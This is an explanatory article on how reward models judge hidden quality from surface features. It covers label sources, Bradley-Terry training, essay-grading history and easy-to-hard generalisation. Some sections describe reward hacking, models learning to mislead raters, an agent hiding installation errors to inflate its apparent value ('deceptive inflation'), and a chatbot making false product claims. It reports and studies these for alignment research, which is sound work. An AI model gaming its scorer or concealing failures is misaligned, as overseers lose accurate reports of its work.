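# Reward models that judge hard-to-observe quality from surface features

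## What a reward model does when quality cannot be seen

A reward model is a trained scorer that stands in for a human judge when developers train an AI system or choose among its outputs. Given a prompt, it either scores one answer or picks the better of two. Developers use reward models because training requires far more judgements than people can supply, and because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply. The quality developers want more of, called the target quality, is sometimes visible in the text, as with correct spelling. Truth, sound reasoning and the promise of a research idea are harder to judge because the text alone may not show them. A reward model then has to estimate them from surface features, which can be seen without checking the answer's substance, such as length, tone, formatting and stated confidence. How far the score can be trusted depends on whether it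 follows the target quality or only the features that tend to accompany it.

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to the question of why the Earth has seasons. The first reads, in full, "Because its axis is tilted." The second is four paragraphs long, with headings. It describes the Earth's orbit as an ellipse, puts the Sun about 147 million kilometres away in January and 152 million in July, and confidently concludes that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. The distances are right, but the conclusion is wrong, since the northern hemisphere has summer in July, when the Earth is farther away. A reward model that cannot check the astronomy can judge only by the length, headings, exact figures and confident tone, all of which favour the wrong answer.

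A reward model built from a large language model has learned enough school science to get this question right. When it hasn't learned the answer to a question and can't work it out, it is in the same position as the ignorant scorer.

### From preference pairs to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the language model, called the policy because it writes the answers, against the reward model's scores.

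Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for one prompt and a label marking the better one. Comparisons suit this purpose because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. As Lambert points out, the "chosen" answer is only better than the one it was compared with. An answer can therefore be labeled "chosen" even when both answers are false.

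The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts the reward model, using a rule called the Bradley-Terry model, until the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher number.

Developers then use the score to select answers or to train the policy directly. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. Rejection sampling adds a step in which developers fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring answers; according to Lambert, it usually uses 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's answers, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Most training runs include a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from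 those of the starting policy.

A flawed scorer does damage whether it is used to select answers or to train the policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a scorer that rewards length without adequately checking correctness. Best-of-n selection then keeps the wordy candidates, and training makes the policy wordy. Best-of-n can only return something the policy already writes, while training can make a very rare kind of answer common.

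The same problems affect the automatic metrics long used in machine translation and summarisation, which also take a text and return a score. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that the two fields do much the same work but rarely cite each other (fewer than 10 percent of citations cross between them), and so keep making the same mistakes. The important difference is that a metric is used to monitor a system, whereas a reward model is used to steer one, which exposes it to Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

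### Four reasons the quality stays out of sight

Checking an answer often takes too long. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (several thousand words). Panels of three to five readers with no time limit had established the correct answers, but few labelling budgets cover that much work.

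In other cases the rater has enough time but lacks the knowledge. In *Essay Assessment with Latent Semantic Analysis*, Miller imagines a student essay on the human heart that consistently confuses the left and right ventricles. A marker who knows anatomy may deduct many marks for this. Miller argued that essay-scoring software of the time would miss the mistake. A rater who never studied anatomy is not much more likely to notice it.

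A forecast that a drug will pass its final trial is hard to judge for a different reason. The trial has no result yet when raters label the forecast, so they cannot tell whether it is right, however much time or expertise they have. They can still judge whether it sounds well reasoned, which is of some use.

Finally, the quality may lie in the process behind the output. A solution to a mathematics problem can reach the right number through two errors that cancel. Lambert notes that an outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer is correct, so its training does not capture reasoning errors. To catch them, someone has to label the individual steps, and the labels cover only the steps that the policy wrote down.

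It matters which of these obstacles a project faces, because money buys time and expertise but cannot buy next year's trial result.

### Quality, judgement and prediction

In discussions of reward models, "quality" often refers to three things: the target quality, a rater's judgement of it, and the reward model's prediction of that judgement. Wen and colleagues treat these as separate rewards. Their oracle reward is what the designers want, such as a program that works. Their human reward is an individual rater's judgement under time pressure. The reward used in training is an automatic imitation of the human reward. It is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the target quality, and it can be wrong because the rater misjudged the output or because the model mispredicted the rater's judgement.

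Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows what happens when a rule predicts raters' verdicts well but those verdicts are often wrong. In a pilot study, raters with Python experience checked each program by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests, whereas the benchmark's own problems come with 34 tests on average. Wen and colleagues imitated the raters with a rule that approved any program that passed the two simplest tests. The rule's verdicts correlated with the human ones at 0.59, nearly as well as the humans correlated with each other (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.49, so the rule predicted them better than correctness did. Refining the rule further would have achieved little, since a perfect imitation of these raters would approve every bug they overlooked. Even before any optimisation, their verdicts were wrong on 31.3 percent of the programs.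 On the reading task, the raters were wrong more than 40 percent of the time, when guessing at random would give an error rate of 50 percent.

When raters cannot check an answer's quality, they fall back on other cues. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of people evaluating the output of language models, found that they relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. They also merged separate criteria into a few overall impressions, and over time became more willing to accept speculative content as "good enough". The participants reported overwhelming cognitive load, so a rested reader with one answer to judge might well do better. But paid labellers work through answers in bulk, so their conditions are probably closer to those in the study.

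A reward model can also introduce errors of its own when it predicts raters' judgments. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three preference datasets and found that the labels favoured longer answers only slightly. Yet reward models trained on those datasets gave scores whose correlation with length ranged from 0.55 to 0.72. The correlation was highest for a set of question-answering pairs with human labels, on which the reward model picked the preferred answer only 61.5 percent of the time. The lean in the labels and the correlation in the scores are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly, but the results suggest that the reward models did not faithfully reproduce the raters' judgments.

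One reason for such failures is that a comparison records which answer an annotator preferred but not why. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) lists helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity among the things annotators weigh at once, and warns that a model trained only on the result may come to favour longer or politer responses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the more general point that reducing a rich objective to one number gives different behaviours the same reward. Wahi observes, however, that a single score can preserve exactly the ordering a task needs, and that a score which is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks them correctly. Errors do harm when they differ between answers and the optimiser can reach the answers they favour.

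The usual test of a reward model compares its choices with human labels held back from training, which come from the same sort of rater working under the same conditions. Passing this test shows that the model predicts the raters' judgements well, but not whether those judgements are right. To check that, the model's makers need a gold reward, a more trusted measure that they keep out of training and compare with the model's score. As Wahi says, "true reward" is an idealisation. In practice the gold reward will be expert review or an independently written set of tests, each with its own faults, and a study should state which it used.

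### When a surface feature is good evidence

A sound reward model takes length into account, because extra length sometimes carries useful information. A recipe that includes the oven temperature, for example, is longer and better than one that leaves it out. Singhal and colleagues allow that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise where it reflects more information, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) treats surface features in general as partly informative about quality. Estimating quality from these features is ordinary inference, like a doctor taking a temperature to help detect an infection that cannot be seen. Without such inference, a reward model would often have no basis for a score.

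The problem is spurious features, which correlate with the target quality in the data but add nothing to it when the substance is held fixed. Lamparth and colleagues formally define a feature as spurious if, given the prompt and all the other features, the expected true reward does not change with it. Their definition is relative to a particular collection of outputs. This qualification is important because optimisation changes the collection.

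Suppose half of a policy's answers are long and half are short, and that 70 percent of the long answers and 50 percent of the short ones are correct. Overall accuracy is 60 percent. If a reward model scores only length, best-of-2 sampling picks a long answer whenever at least one of the two is long, which happens 75 percent of the time. Accuracy therefore rises to 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 50, or 65 percent. Now suppose the policy is trained on the same score and learns to pad its short answers without making them more accurate. Every answer is now long, so length no longer helps identify the answers more likely to be correct. The average score is at its maximum, but accuracy is back at 60 percent.

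Selection is safe here only because the example is simple. With a large enough n, the longest answer in the batch may ramble or repeat itself, and the 70 percent figure will not hold for such answers.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy score in ways that do not raise the target quality. Wahi reports that in one production system, an automated change to a prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge model approved from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Overoptimisation is the worse stage, in which the target quality falls as the proxy score keeps rising.

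### Grading essays by computer in the 1960s

Educational researchers faced this problem long before language models. In December 1964, a project at the University of Connecticut began to grade school essays by computer. Ellis Page coined two words for its central difficulty in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. A "trin" is a variable of intrinsic interest to the human judge, such as aptness of word choice, and a "prox" is something the computer can measure to approximate it, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

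At least four teachers rated each of 272 essays, and a regression found the weights on thirty proxes that best reproduced the ratings. Average word length correlated with the ratings at 0.51 and essay length at 0.32, while all thirty proxes together reached 0.71. Four human judges and the computer then graded 138 essays that had not been used to set the weights. Page printed the correlations between each pair of the five judges, which ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, under the heading "Which One is the Computer?" without naming the judges. He concluded that, for practical purposes, nobody could tell the five apart.

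Predicting the teachers' ratings was a real achievement. But although Page defined trins as the intrinsic qualities, in the first trial the teachers' overall ratings "formed the trins", which merges the target with the judgement of it. This matters for creativity, where the proxes predicted teachers' pooled ratings about as well as they did for mechanics (0.71 against 0.69). That result is evidence about how teachers rate creativity, but it doesn't show that the program measured creativity itself. There is some reason to doubt that it did, since the programs largely ignored the order of words, and shuffling an essay's sentences would have left nearly all thirty measurements unchanged.

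Critics raised this problem at the time and afterwards. According to Miller, the most serious charge against the system was that a program which considers only surface features cannot reliably judge meaning or coherence. Another was that students could cheat it. In response, later versions used a root of essay length instead of the length itself, so that each extra page added less to the score than the one before. That makes padding less effective, but a clever student could still inflate some other prox. Page was untroubled, telling Education Week (1995) that the goal was to measure the trins but that "the proxes do a good job". They did for the original essays, presumably because those students were writing for their teachers and had no reason to use long words to raise a computer's score.

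### The order of work

Anyone who builds a reward model, or decides whether to trust one, meets these problems in a fairly settled order. The first is the choice of labels, which includes who judges, how much time they have, and what evidence they see. Training then turns the labels into weights on whatever features predict them. Testing should include cases where style and substance differ in quality, as well as controlled pairs. The two outputs in a controlled pair are built to differ in one known respect, so the tester can trace a difference in score to it. The developers then optimise a policy against the score while monitoring the gold reward.

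If the gold reward stalls or falls, developers can try to remove the offending feature from the score. They can also replace the numerical score with a generative reward model, which writes an assessment before its verdict, or with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge marks one by one. After any such repair, they need to test again on fresh outputs from a policy trained against the repaired score. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty, the answers became shorter, but the policy became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

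## Choosing labels for a quality the rater cannot check

A reward model learns only from its labels, so the developer's first decision is where to get them. Developers can buy quick ratings from crowd workers or pay experts to check answers properly. They can collect ratings after the consequences of an answer are known, or use recorded outcomes. They can also label only the easy cases, where people know the right answer, and hope that the reward model generalizes to the hard ones. These sources differ in price and, more importantly, in what the rater can see.

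### Quick ratings

Quick ratings are the cheapest labels, but they measure truth poorly. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked crowd workers to judge 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group marked each text for ten kinds of error. A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source lowered it much less.

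The workers' error marks had a worse problem. In a second experiment, models wrote 1,500 texts, some under hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious. The three researchers carefully checked 300 of them. The table gives the percentage of texts in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style of the text | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
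| No style instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The workers ranked the three styles in the reverse of the researchers' order. A reward model trained on the workers' marks would learn to prefer the style with the most errors. The researchers' percentages are rough because they come from only about 60 texts per style (300 texts across five styles), and the researchers don't claim to be unbiased judges. Cautious texts also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. Even so, the workers missed most of the errors in the authoritative texts, and small samples can hardly explain a gap between 2.2 and 24.6 percent.

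Lack of time is a likelier cause than carelessness. When Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different prompt, the workers rated them lower more than 97 percent of the time, which suggests they were paying attention. Workers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the job paid £0.60 per pair of texts and median earnings exceeded £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two texts for every kind of error. First impressions probably mattered too, because workers also marked the mismatched answers as less factual, even though a text's factual accuracy doesn't depend on the prompt.

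Studies from 2025 and 2026 give little reason to trust quick ratings more. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that crowd workers' ratings agreed poorly with experts' and were higher on average for 18 of 21 components of empathy. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers agreed with trained human coders less than language models did. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to discourage workers from using a chatbot.

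The problem is worse with longer texts. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports spending almost £800 on crowd judgements. Even after participant screening and several pilots, only 24 percent of the workers passed a simple attention check. The paper concludes that crowd workers are unsuited to tasks that combine long inputs with subjective judgement.

Educated raters with good records can also be persuaded. All the raters in *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) had at least an undergraduate degree and an approval rate of 99 percent or more, but arguments written by language models shifted their ratings of how plausible an answer was. Longer arguments did not raise the ratings more than shorter ones, so correcting for length would not have solved the problem.

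### Experts with time and tools

Paying people who know the subject and giving them time to look things up helps, as the researchers' column in the table suggests, but expert labels still contain mistakes. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites estimated expert accuracy of 89.8 percent on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many fields, and at most 72 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

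Few projects can afford expert labels for a whole training set, but a small expert-labelled sample is still worth buying. It shows how far the cheap labels can be trusted and can serve as the gold reward later. It can also be used to check a language model that acts as a rater. In *Real-World Summarization*, two language models passed the attention check that most workers failed, but using one of them without validation would have led to underestimating the errors that mattered most to the business.

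A checklist is a cheaper way to improve labels. When Hosking and colleagues had workers look for specific errors before giving an overall score, the scores followed the marked errors more closely. The checklist corrects how much weight raters give to the mistakes they find, but it doesn't help with mistakes they miss.

### When the rater sees only part of what happened

Expertise is of limited use to a rater who can't see the relevant facts. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when developers train on such a rater's preferences as if the rater had seen everything.

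Let s be the full sequence of events and O(s) the part the rater observes, such as a log file. G(s) is the true value of the events to the rater. On seeing the log, the rater forms a belief B about which events could have produced it, and judges the log by its expected value:

G_obs(s) = the average of G(s′), with s′ drawn from B(s′ | O(s))

With unlimited comparisons, ordinary training recovers G_obs, up to a constant, when the developers wanted G. The rater's mistakes come in two forms:

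- overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

For a policy π, J(π) is the average true value of what it does, and J_obs(π) is the average apparent value. Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the average amounts by which the rater overestimates and underestimates the true value. Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing a policy with a reference policy. In "deceptive inflation", Ē⁺ and J_obs are both higher, so the policy looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more. In "overjustification", Ē⁻ and J are both lower, so the rater underestimates the policy less, but its true value is also lower. They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

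Their theorem assumes that the events fully determine the log. Take a policy π that is best by true value but not by apparent value, and a policy π′ that is best by apparent value but not by true value. Then at least one of the following holds:

- Ē⁺(π′) > Ē⁺(π) and J_obs(π′) > J_obs(π), which is deceptive inflation
- Ē⁻(π′) < Ē⁻(π) and J(π′) < J(π), which is overjustification

For any policy, J_obs − J equals Ē⁺ − Ē⁻. Going from π to π′ raises J_obs and lowers J, so the difference grows, which means that Ē⁺ must rise or Ē⁻ must fall.

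In one example, an agent has installed graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. Success brings the total to 11, and a failure that appears in the log brings it to −4. The agent can also suppress error messages. A hidden failure brings the total to −5 because the rater dislikes concealment, but it leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers.

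Suppose the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees no message about CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. The rater then expects the silent log to be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 for an honest error message.

| Policy | Average true value | Average apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Install, showing errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
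| Install, hiding errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training on these ratings selects the policy that hides errors, with an average overestimation error of 1.5. It selects the honest policy only if the rater believes there is more than a five-sixths chance that silence means a concealed failure.

Suspicious raters can also lead training to select the wrong policy. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten and the rater is 90 percent sure that silence hides a failure. Stopping after the drivers is then the best policy, with a true value of 1, but the rater values its silent log at −4.4. Attempting the installation with errors showing averages −2.5, both in truth and in the rater's estimate. The result is overjustification: training selects the attempt, though it will probably fail, because its log makes clear what happened.

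Showing the rater more information is a better remedy. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive ratings based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information. They also tried building the rater's beliefs into the training. This recovered the best policy in three of four test cases, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. The method required knowing exactly what the rater believed, which was possible only because the rater was simulated.

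These are toy examples, and the theorem doesn't show how large the faults will be. It applies quite widely, though, because the rater in the theory errs only because of missing information, and real raters are unlikely to do better.

### Waiting for the consequences

Sometimes the missing information is about the future. A rater who judges advice immediately must predict how it will turn out, and the advice influences that prediction. If a shop's chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the customer expects 8K and rates the chatbot highly. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed asking for the rating after the outcome. False promises then don't improve the rating, provided the outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed.

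Nobody can have real customers make thousands of bad purchases to produce training labels, so Liang and colleagues simulated them:

1. They created shops offering three versions of a product. The chatbot could see each version's price and eight features, but the customer could not see the features.
2. A language model played a customer with a firm requirement, talked to the chatbot, and bought one version or none.
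3. A simulation revealed whether the purchase met the requirement. The model that generated the outcome did not see the conversation, so the chatbot could not influence it.
4. The simulated customer compared the service at two shops and chose the better one, which gave a preference pair.

A language model labelled all 10,000 such pairs in the training set. To check the labels, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios, and the model's preference matched the majority's in all ten. The result is encouraging, though ten scenarios is a small sample.

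Two hundred people then used chatbots trained on one kind of label or the other. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement. For a suitable purchase, utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
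|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

These chatbots received about the same immediate ratings. They were trained directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Simulated tests using a reward model showed the same pattern, and average utility was −0.71 after training on immediate ratings and 0.18 after training on hindsight ratings.

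The method depends on a simulation that gets the outcomes roughly right. That was manageable for televisions with listed features, but for a forecast about a drug trial, the simulation would have to predict the trial's result, which is the original problem. Keeping the outcome independent of the advice prevents manipulation, but it doesn't give the simulation the knowledge it needs to predict the outcome. Some inaccuracy seems tolerable, since average utility was still 0.12 when a much smaller model simulated the outcomes.

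Hindsight can also be incomplete. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, the customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 model also had them. Customers learned only about the product they had bought, so their feedback didn't penalize the chatbot for leaving out the cheaper one.

Recorded outcomes can serve as labels without any simulation. Developers can look up trial results for past drug forecasts and citations for research papers. These outcomes usually take time to arrive, and they exist only for things somebody tried. A drug that its maker abandoned early has no final trial result, and makers presumably abandon the drugs they think least promising, so the recorded cases aren't a fair sample. Because of luck, even perfectly calibrated forecasts of 80 percent will look wrong one time in five, so developers need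 many outcomes to tell good forecasting from bad.

### Labelling the easy cases

All the label sources so far need a person or an event to settle the hard cases. The alternative is to label only problems that people can check reliably, train the reward model on those, and apply it to problems they can't check. If this works, the reward model can track quality that its labellers can't judge.

There are good reasons to think that a reward model trained on easy cases might also judge hard ones correctly. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A pretrained language model has also already learned a great deal about subjects such as mathematics and biology, so the labels only need to train it to judge answers by their correctness. And because people get the easy cases right, the labels contain few rater errors for the reward model to imitate.

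Hase and colleagues tested part of this idea. They trained language models on easy questions, tested them on hard ones, and calculated the share of the "supervision gap" that easy training recovered:

(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

The gap is the difference in accuracy on hard questions between a model trained on hard questions and the same model without training. If the model gets 50 percent without training, 60 percent after training on hard questions and 58 percent after training on easy ones, easy training has recovered 80 percent of the gap. The researchers used four question sets, ranging from primary-school science to college-level science and mathematics, and defined difficulty in several ways, including school grade and number of reasoning steps. Easy training usually recovered between 70 and 100 percent of the gap, sometimes with only ten examples in the prompt.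 Ten school questions can't teach college physics, so the examples presumably drew out knowledge the model already had.

Easy labels can be a better purchase than hard ones. When Hase and colleagues assumed that hard labels cost twice as much, spending the same money on easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. Easy labels also gave higher accuracy on the college-level set when 10 percent of them and 20 percent of the hard labels were wrong. But the benefit shrinks as the difference in difficulty grows. On college questions, training on eighth-grade questions recovered 74 percent of the gap, and training on third-grade questions recovered 57 percent.

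In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to judge solutions to competition mathematics problems at difficulty levels 1 to 3, then used them on levels 4 and 5. The policy wrote many solutions to each problem, and the final answer was chosen by a vote in which the reward model set each solution's weight. Weighted voting beat a simple majority vote, and the advantage was larger on the harder problems. In a similar test on programming, a reward model trained on introductory problems chose among 16 programs, which raised the share of interview-level problems solved completely from 6.0 percent, for a single program, to 10.7 percent.

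Sun and colleagues got weaker results when they trained a policy against the reward model. Their best small policy reached 34.0 percent on the whole mathematics test, compared with 33.0 percent for an earlier system trained on all levels. But most of the improvement came on the easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1 to 53.8 percent. On the hard ones it rose from 14.9 to 16.0 percent, which is three more problems out of 262. Training on easy questions by checking final answers, with no reward model, had already reached 15.3 percent. The evidence is therefore much stronger for using these reward models to select answers than for training against them.

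Later tests have had mixed results. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) divided six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty and found that transfer between levels was limited and weakened as the gap between them grew. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on hard problems did better at every level than models trained on easier ones, which suggests that correct labels for hard problems are worth having when they exist. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reported a more favourable result, with training on easy instances improving performance on hard ones for every method except plain fine-tuning. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that training on very easy or very hard mathematics questions led to final scores within two points of each other, but a teacher model supplied the feedback, so the result is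 only weak evidence about human labels. These four studies tested models that produce answers, so Sun and colleagues' experiments remain the more direct evidence about reward models.

Memorisation could account for some of the success, because Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the test questions were in their models' pretraining data. A model trained on the answers to a college exam may need only a few examples to start repeating them, but memorised answers would not help with a question nobody has answered.

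All these experiments also used problems with known correct answers, which were needed to measure the results. It is still unknown whether the method works for judging how promising a research idea is or how wise a policy recommendation is. In those areas, easy answers that sound right usually are right, so a reward model trained on them may learn to reward answers for sounding right. It would then misjudge hard cases where a wrong answer sounds right. Developers can reduce this risk by including fluent wrong answers and clumsy right ones among the easy examples. I expect the method to work best when a hard problem is a longer version of an easy one, as in much of mathematics.

 

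### Matching labels to the hidden quality

Most projects have more than one quality that raters cannot check and will need a mixture of labels. The table gives a starting point for each case.

| Why the rater cannot see the quality | Labels to start with | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking takes too long | Thorough checks on a sample, with quick ratings only for visible qualities such as tone | Hours of work per answer | Quick raters trust confident errors |
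| The rater lacks the knowledge | Experts, plus easy cases with known answers | Expert fees | Experts make mistakes, and transfer weakens as the difficulty gap widens |
| The rater sees only part of an agent's work | Full records for some cases, partial records for the rest | Time to read the records | The policy hides failures or wastes effort on looking good |
| The value depends on what the user does next | Ratings after real or simulated consequences | Building and checking the simulation | Users never learn about the options they passed over |
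| The outcome lies in the future | Recorded outcomes of similar past cases | Delay and small samples | Luck, and no records for what nobody tried |
| The quality lies in the reasoning | Step-by-step labels on problems that people can check | Labelling every step | The written steps leave out part of the process |
| Nobody can judge the hard cases | Easy cases, including some where style and correctness disagree | Finding suitable cases | No direct way to confirm that the reward model still works |

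## How training gives weight to surface features

Because the labels don't include the raters' reasons, training can give weight to any feature that helps a reward model predict which answer raters preferred, whether that feature is part of the answer's substance or its surface.

### The score, the rule and the loss

A language model is a neural network that converts text into long lists of numbers, which it normally uses to predict the next word. The extra layer in a reward model turns one of these lists into the score:

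r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and h(x, y) is the list of numbers the network has computed by the end of the answer. The layer multiplies each number by a weight from the list w, sums the results, and adds a constant b. Training changes both the weights and the network underneath, so a reward model can use features the language model already had or develop new ones.

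The Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each answer a 50 percent chance, and a lead of 2 points gives the leader 88 percent. The loss on a preference pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner:

loss = −log σ(r_win − r_lose)

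As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, only the gap between the scores matters. Adding 10 points to every answer's score changes no probability, and neither does adding a different constant for each prompt. A score of 3.2 is therefore meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

A training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write out the size of the step. For the weights in the last layer it is

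change in w = η × (1 − σ(r_win − r_lose)) × (h_win − h_lose)

where η is a small step size that the developers choose. The middle factor measures how wrong the model was about the pair:

| Winner's lead before the step | Probability given to the winner | Loss | Middle factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

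The last factor, h_win − h_lose, contains every difference between the two answers that the network represents, including differences in surface features. The step gives some weight to each of these differences.

As an illustration, take a model with just three features and all its weights at zero. The winning answer is correct, runs to 400 words and contains a list. The losing answer is wrong, runs to 200 words and has no list. With a step size of 0.1, the step looks like this:

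| Feature | Winner | Loser | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (1 or 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Length in hundreds of words | 4 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Contains a list (1 or 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |

Length gains the most weight, even if the rater chose the answer only because it was correct. This depends on the units, and length would have gained only 0.01 if it were measured in thousands of words. Other pairs can undo the mistake if longer answers lose as often as they win, because the steps on length then roughly cancel out while the steps on correctness accumulate. If longer answers win more often, some weight on length remains.

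### A scorer with one feature

A reward model whose only input is a surface feature can still predict quality if the two are correlated. Suppose, for illustration, that answer quality and length each follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), with a correlation of 0.6. The model's best estimate of an answer's quality is then 0.6 times its length, so an answer one unit longer than average gets a predicted quality 0.6 units above average. Training on comparisons may stretch or shrink that scale, but it doesn't change the ranking.

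For two answers drawn at random, the difference in quality and the difference in the feature also have a correlation of 0.6. The chance that they have the same sign, so that the model picks the better answer, is

1/2 + arcsin(0.6)/π ≈ 0.705

The model ranks 70.5 percent of pairs correctly without access to quality. The question-answering reward model that Singhal and colleagues studied matched the human labels on 61.5 percent of pairs. Accuracy in that range is not evidence that a model has learned to judge substance.

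Now let the model also read some of the substance. Give it a second input equal to the true quality plus random error, and let it combine the two inputs in the best possible way:

| What the model can read | Weight on substance | Weight on surface feature | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface feature only | none | 0.60 | 70.5% |
| Also quality, with an error as large as the spread in quality | 0.39 | 0.37 | 78.5% |
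| Also quality, with an error half that size | 0.72 | 0.17 | 86.1% |
| Also quality, with no error | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

In the second row, the surface feature gets nearly as much weight as the substance. This is not a training error, because without the surface feature the model would rank only 75 percent of pairs correctly. The weight on the surface feature falls only as the model gets better at measuring the substance, so the model should rely most on surface features for the qualities that are hardest to observe.

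If new answers have the same spread of the surface feature but the feature no longer correlates with quality, the model in the second row drops to about 70 percent, which is worse than if it had ignored the feature.

### Why better evidence does not crowd them out

The illustration assumes that the model combines its evidence perfectly. Real training is likely to give substance too little weight, even when the text contains all the evidence needed to judge it.

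Reward models learn to give weight to surface features partly because those features predict the labels in most datasets. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) counted such features in several large collections of preference pairs. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. Lists appeared in 39 percent of the preferred answers and 32 percent of the others. In comparisons that GPT-4 judged for the AlpacaEval benchmark, 32 percent of the preferred answers contained bold text, against 9 percent of the others.

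Test sets have similar patterns. *UNMASK* (2026) reports an automatic search for shortcuts in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Surface cues predicted the labels in most of its six subsets. In the safety subset, an apologetic refusal predicted the label with a precision of 1.00. In the subset for following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate cues reliably predicted the label. These labels aren't training data, but a model that had learned the same shortcuts elsewhere would score well on them.

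Surface features also differ in almost every pair. Suppose the longer answer wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons. Early in training, 600 steps raise the weight on length and 400 lower it, a net gain of 200 steps if the steps are similar in size. Knowing which ventricle of the heart pumps blood to the lungs might settle one comparison in the thousand. A specific piece of knowledge can't gain as much weight as length unless the network connects it to a more general feature, such as one for false statements, which would gain weight from every pair in which only one answer is false.

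Another explanation is that surface features are easier to learn. Neural networks tend to learn simple features before complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, early in training, a simplified network learns a spurious feature faster than the real one if the spurious feature is common and strong enough. The theorem is about classifiers in general, so it supports the explanation but doesn't show how large the effect is in reward models.

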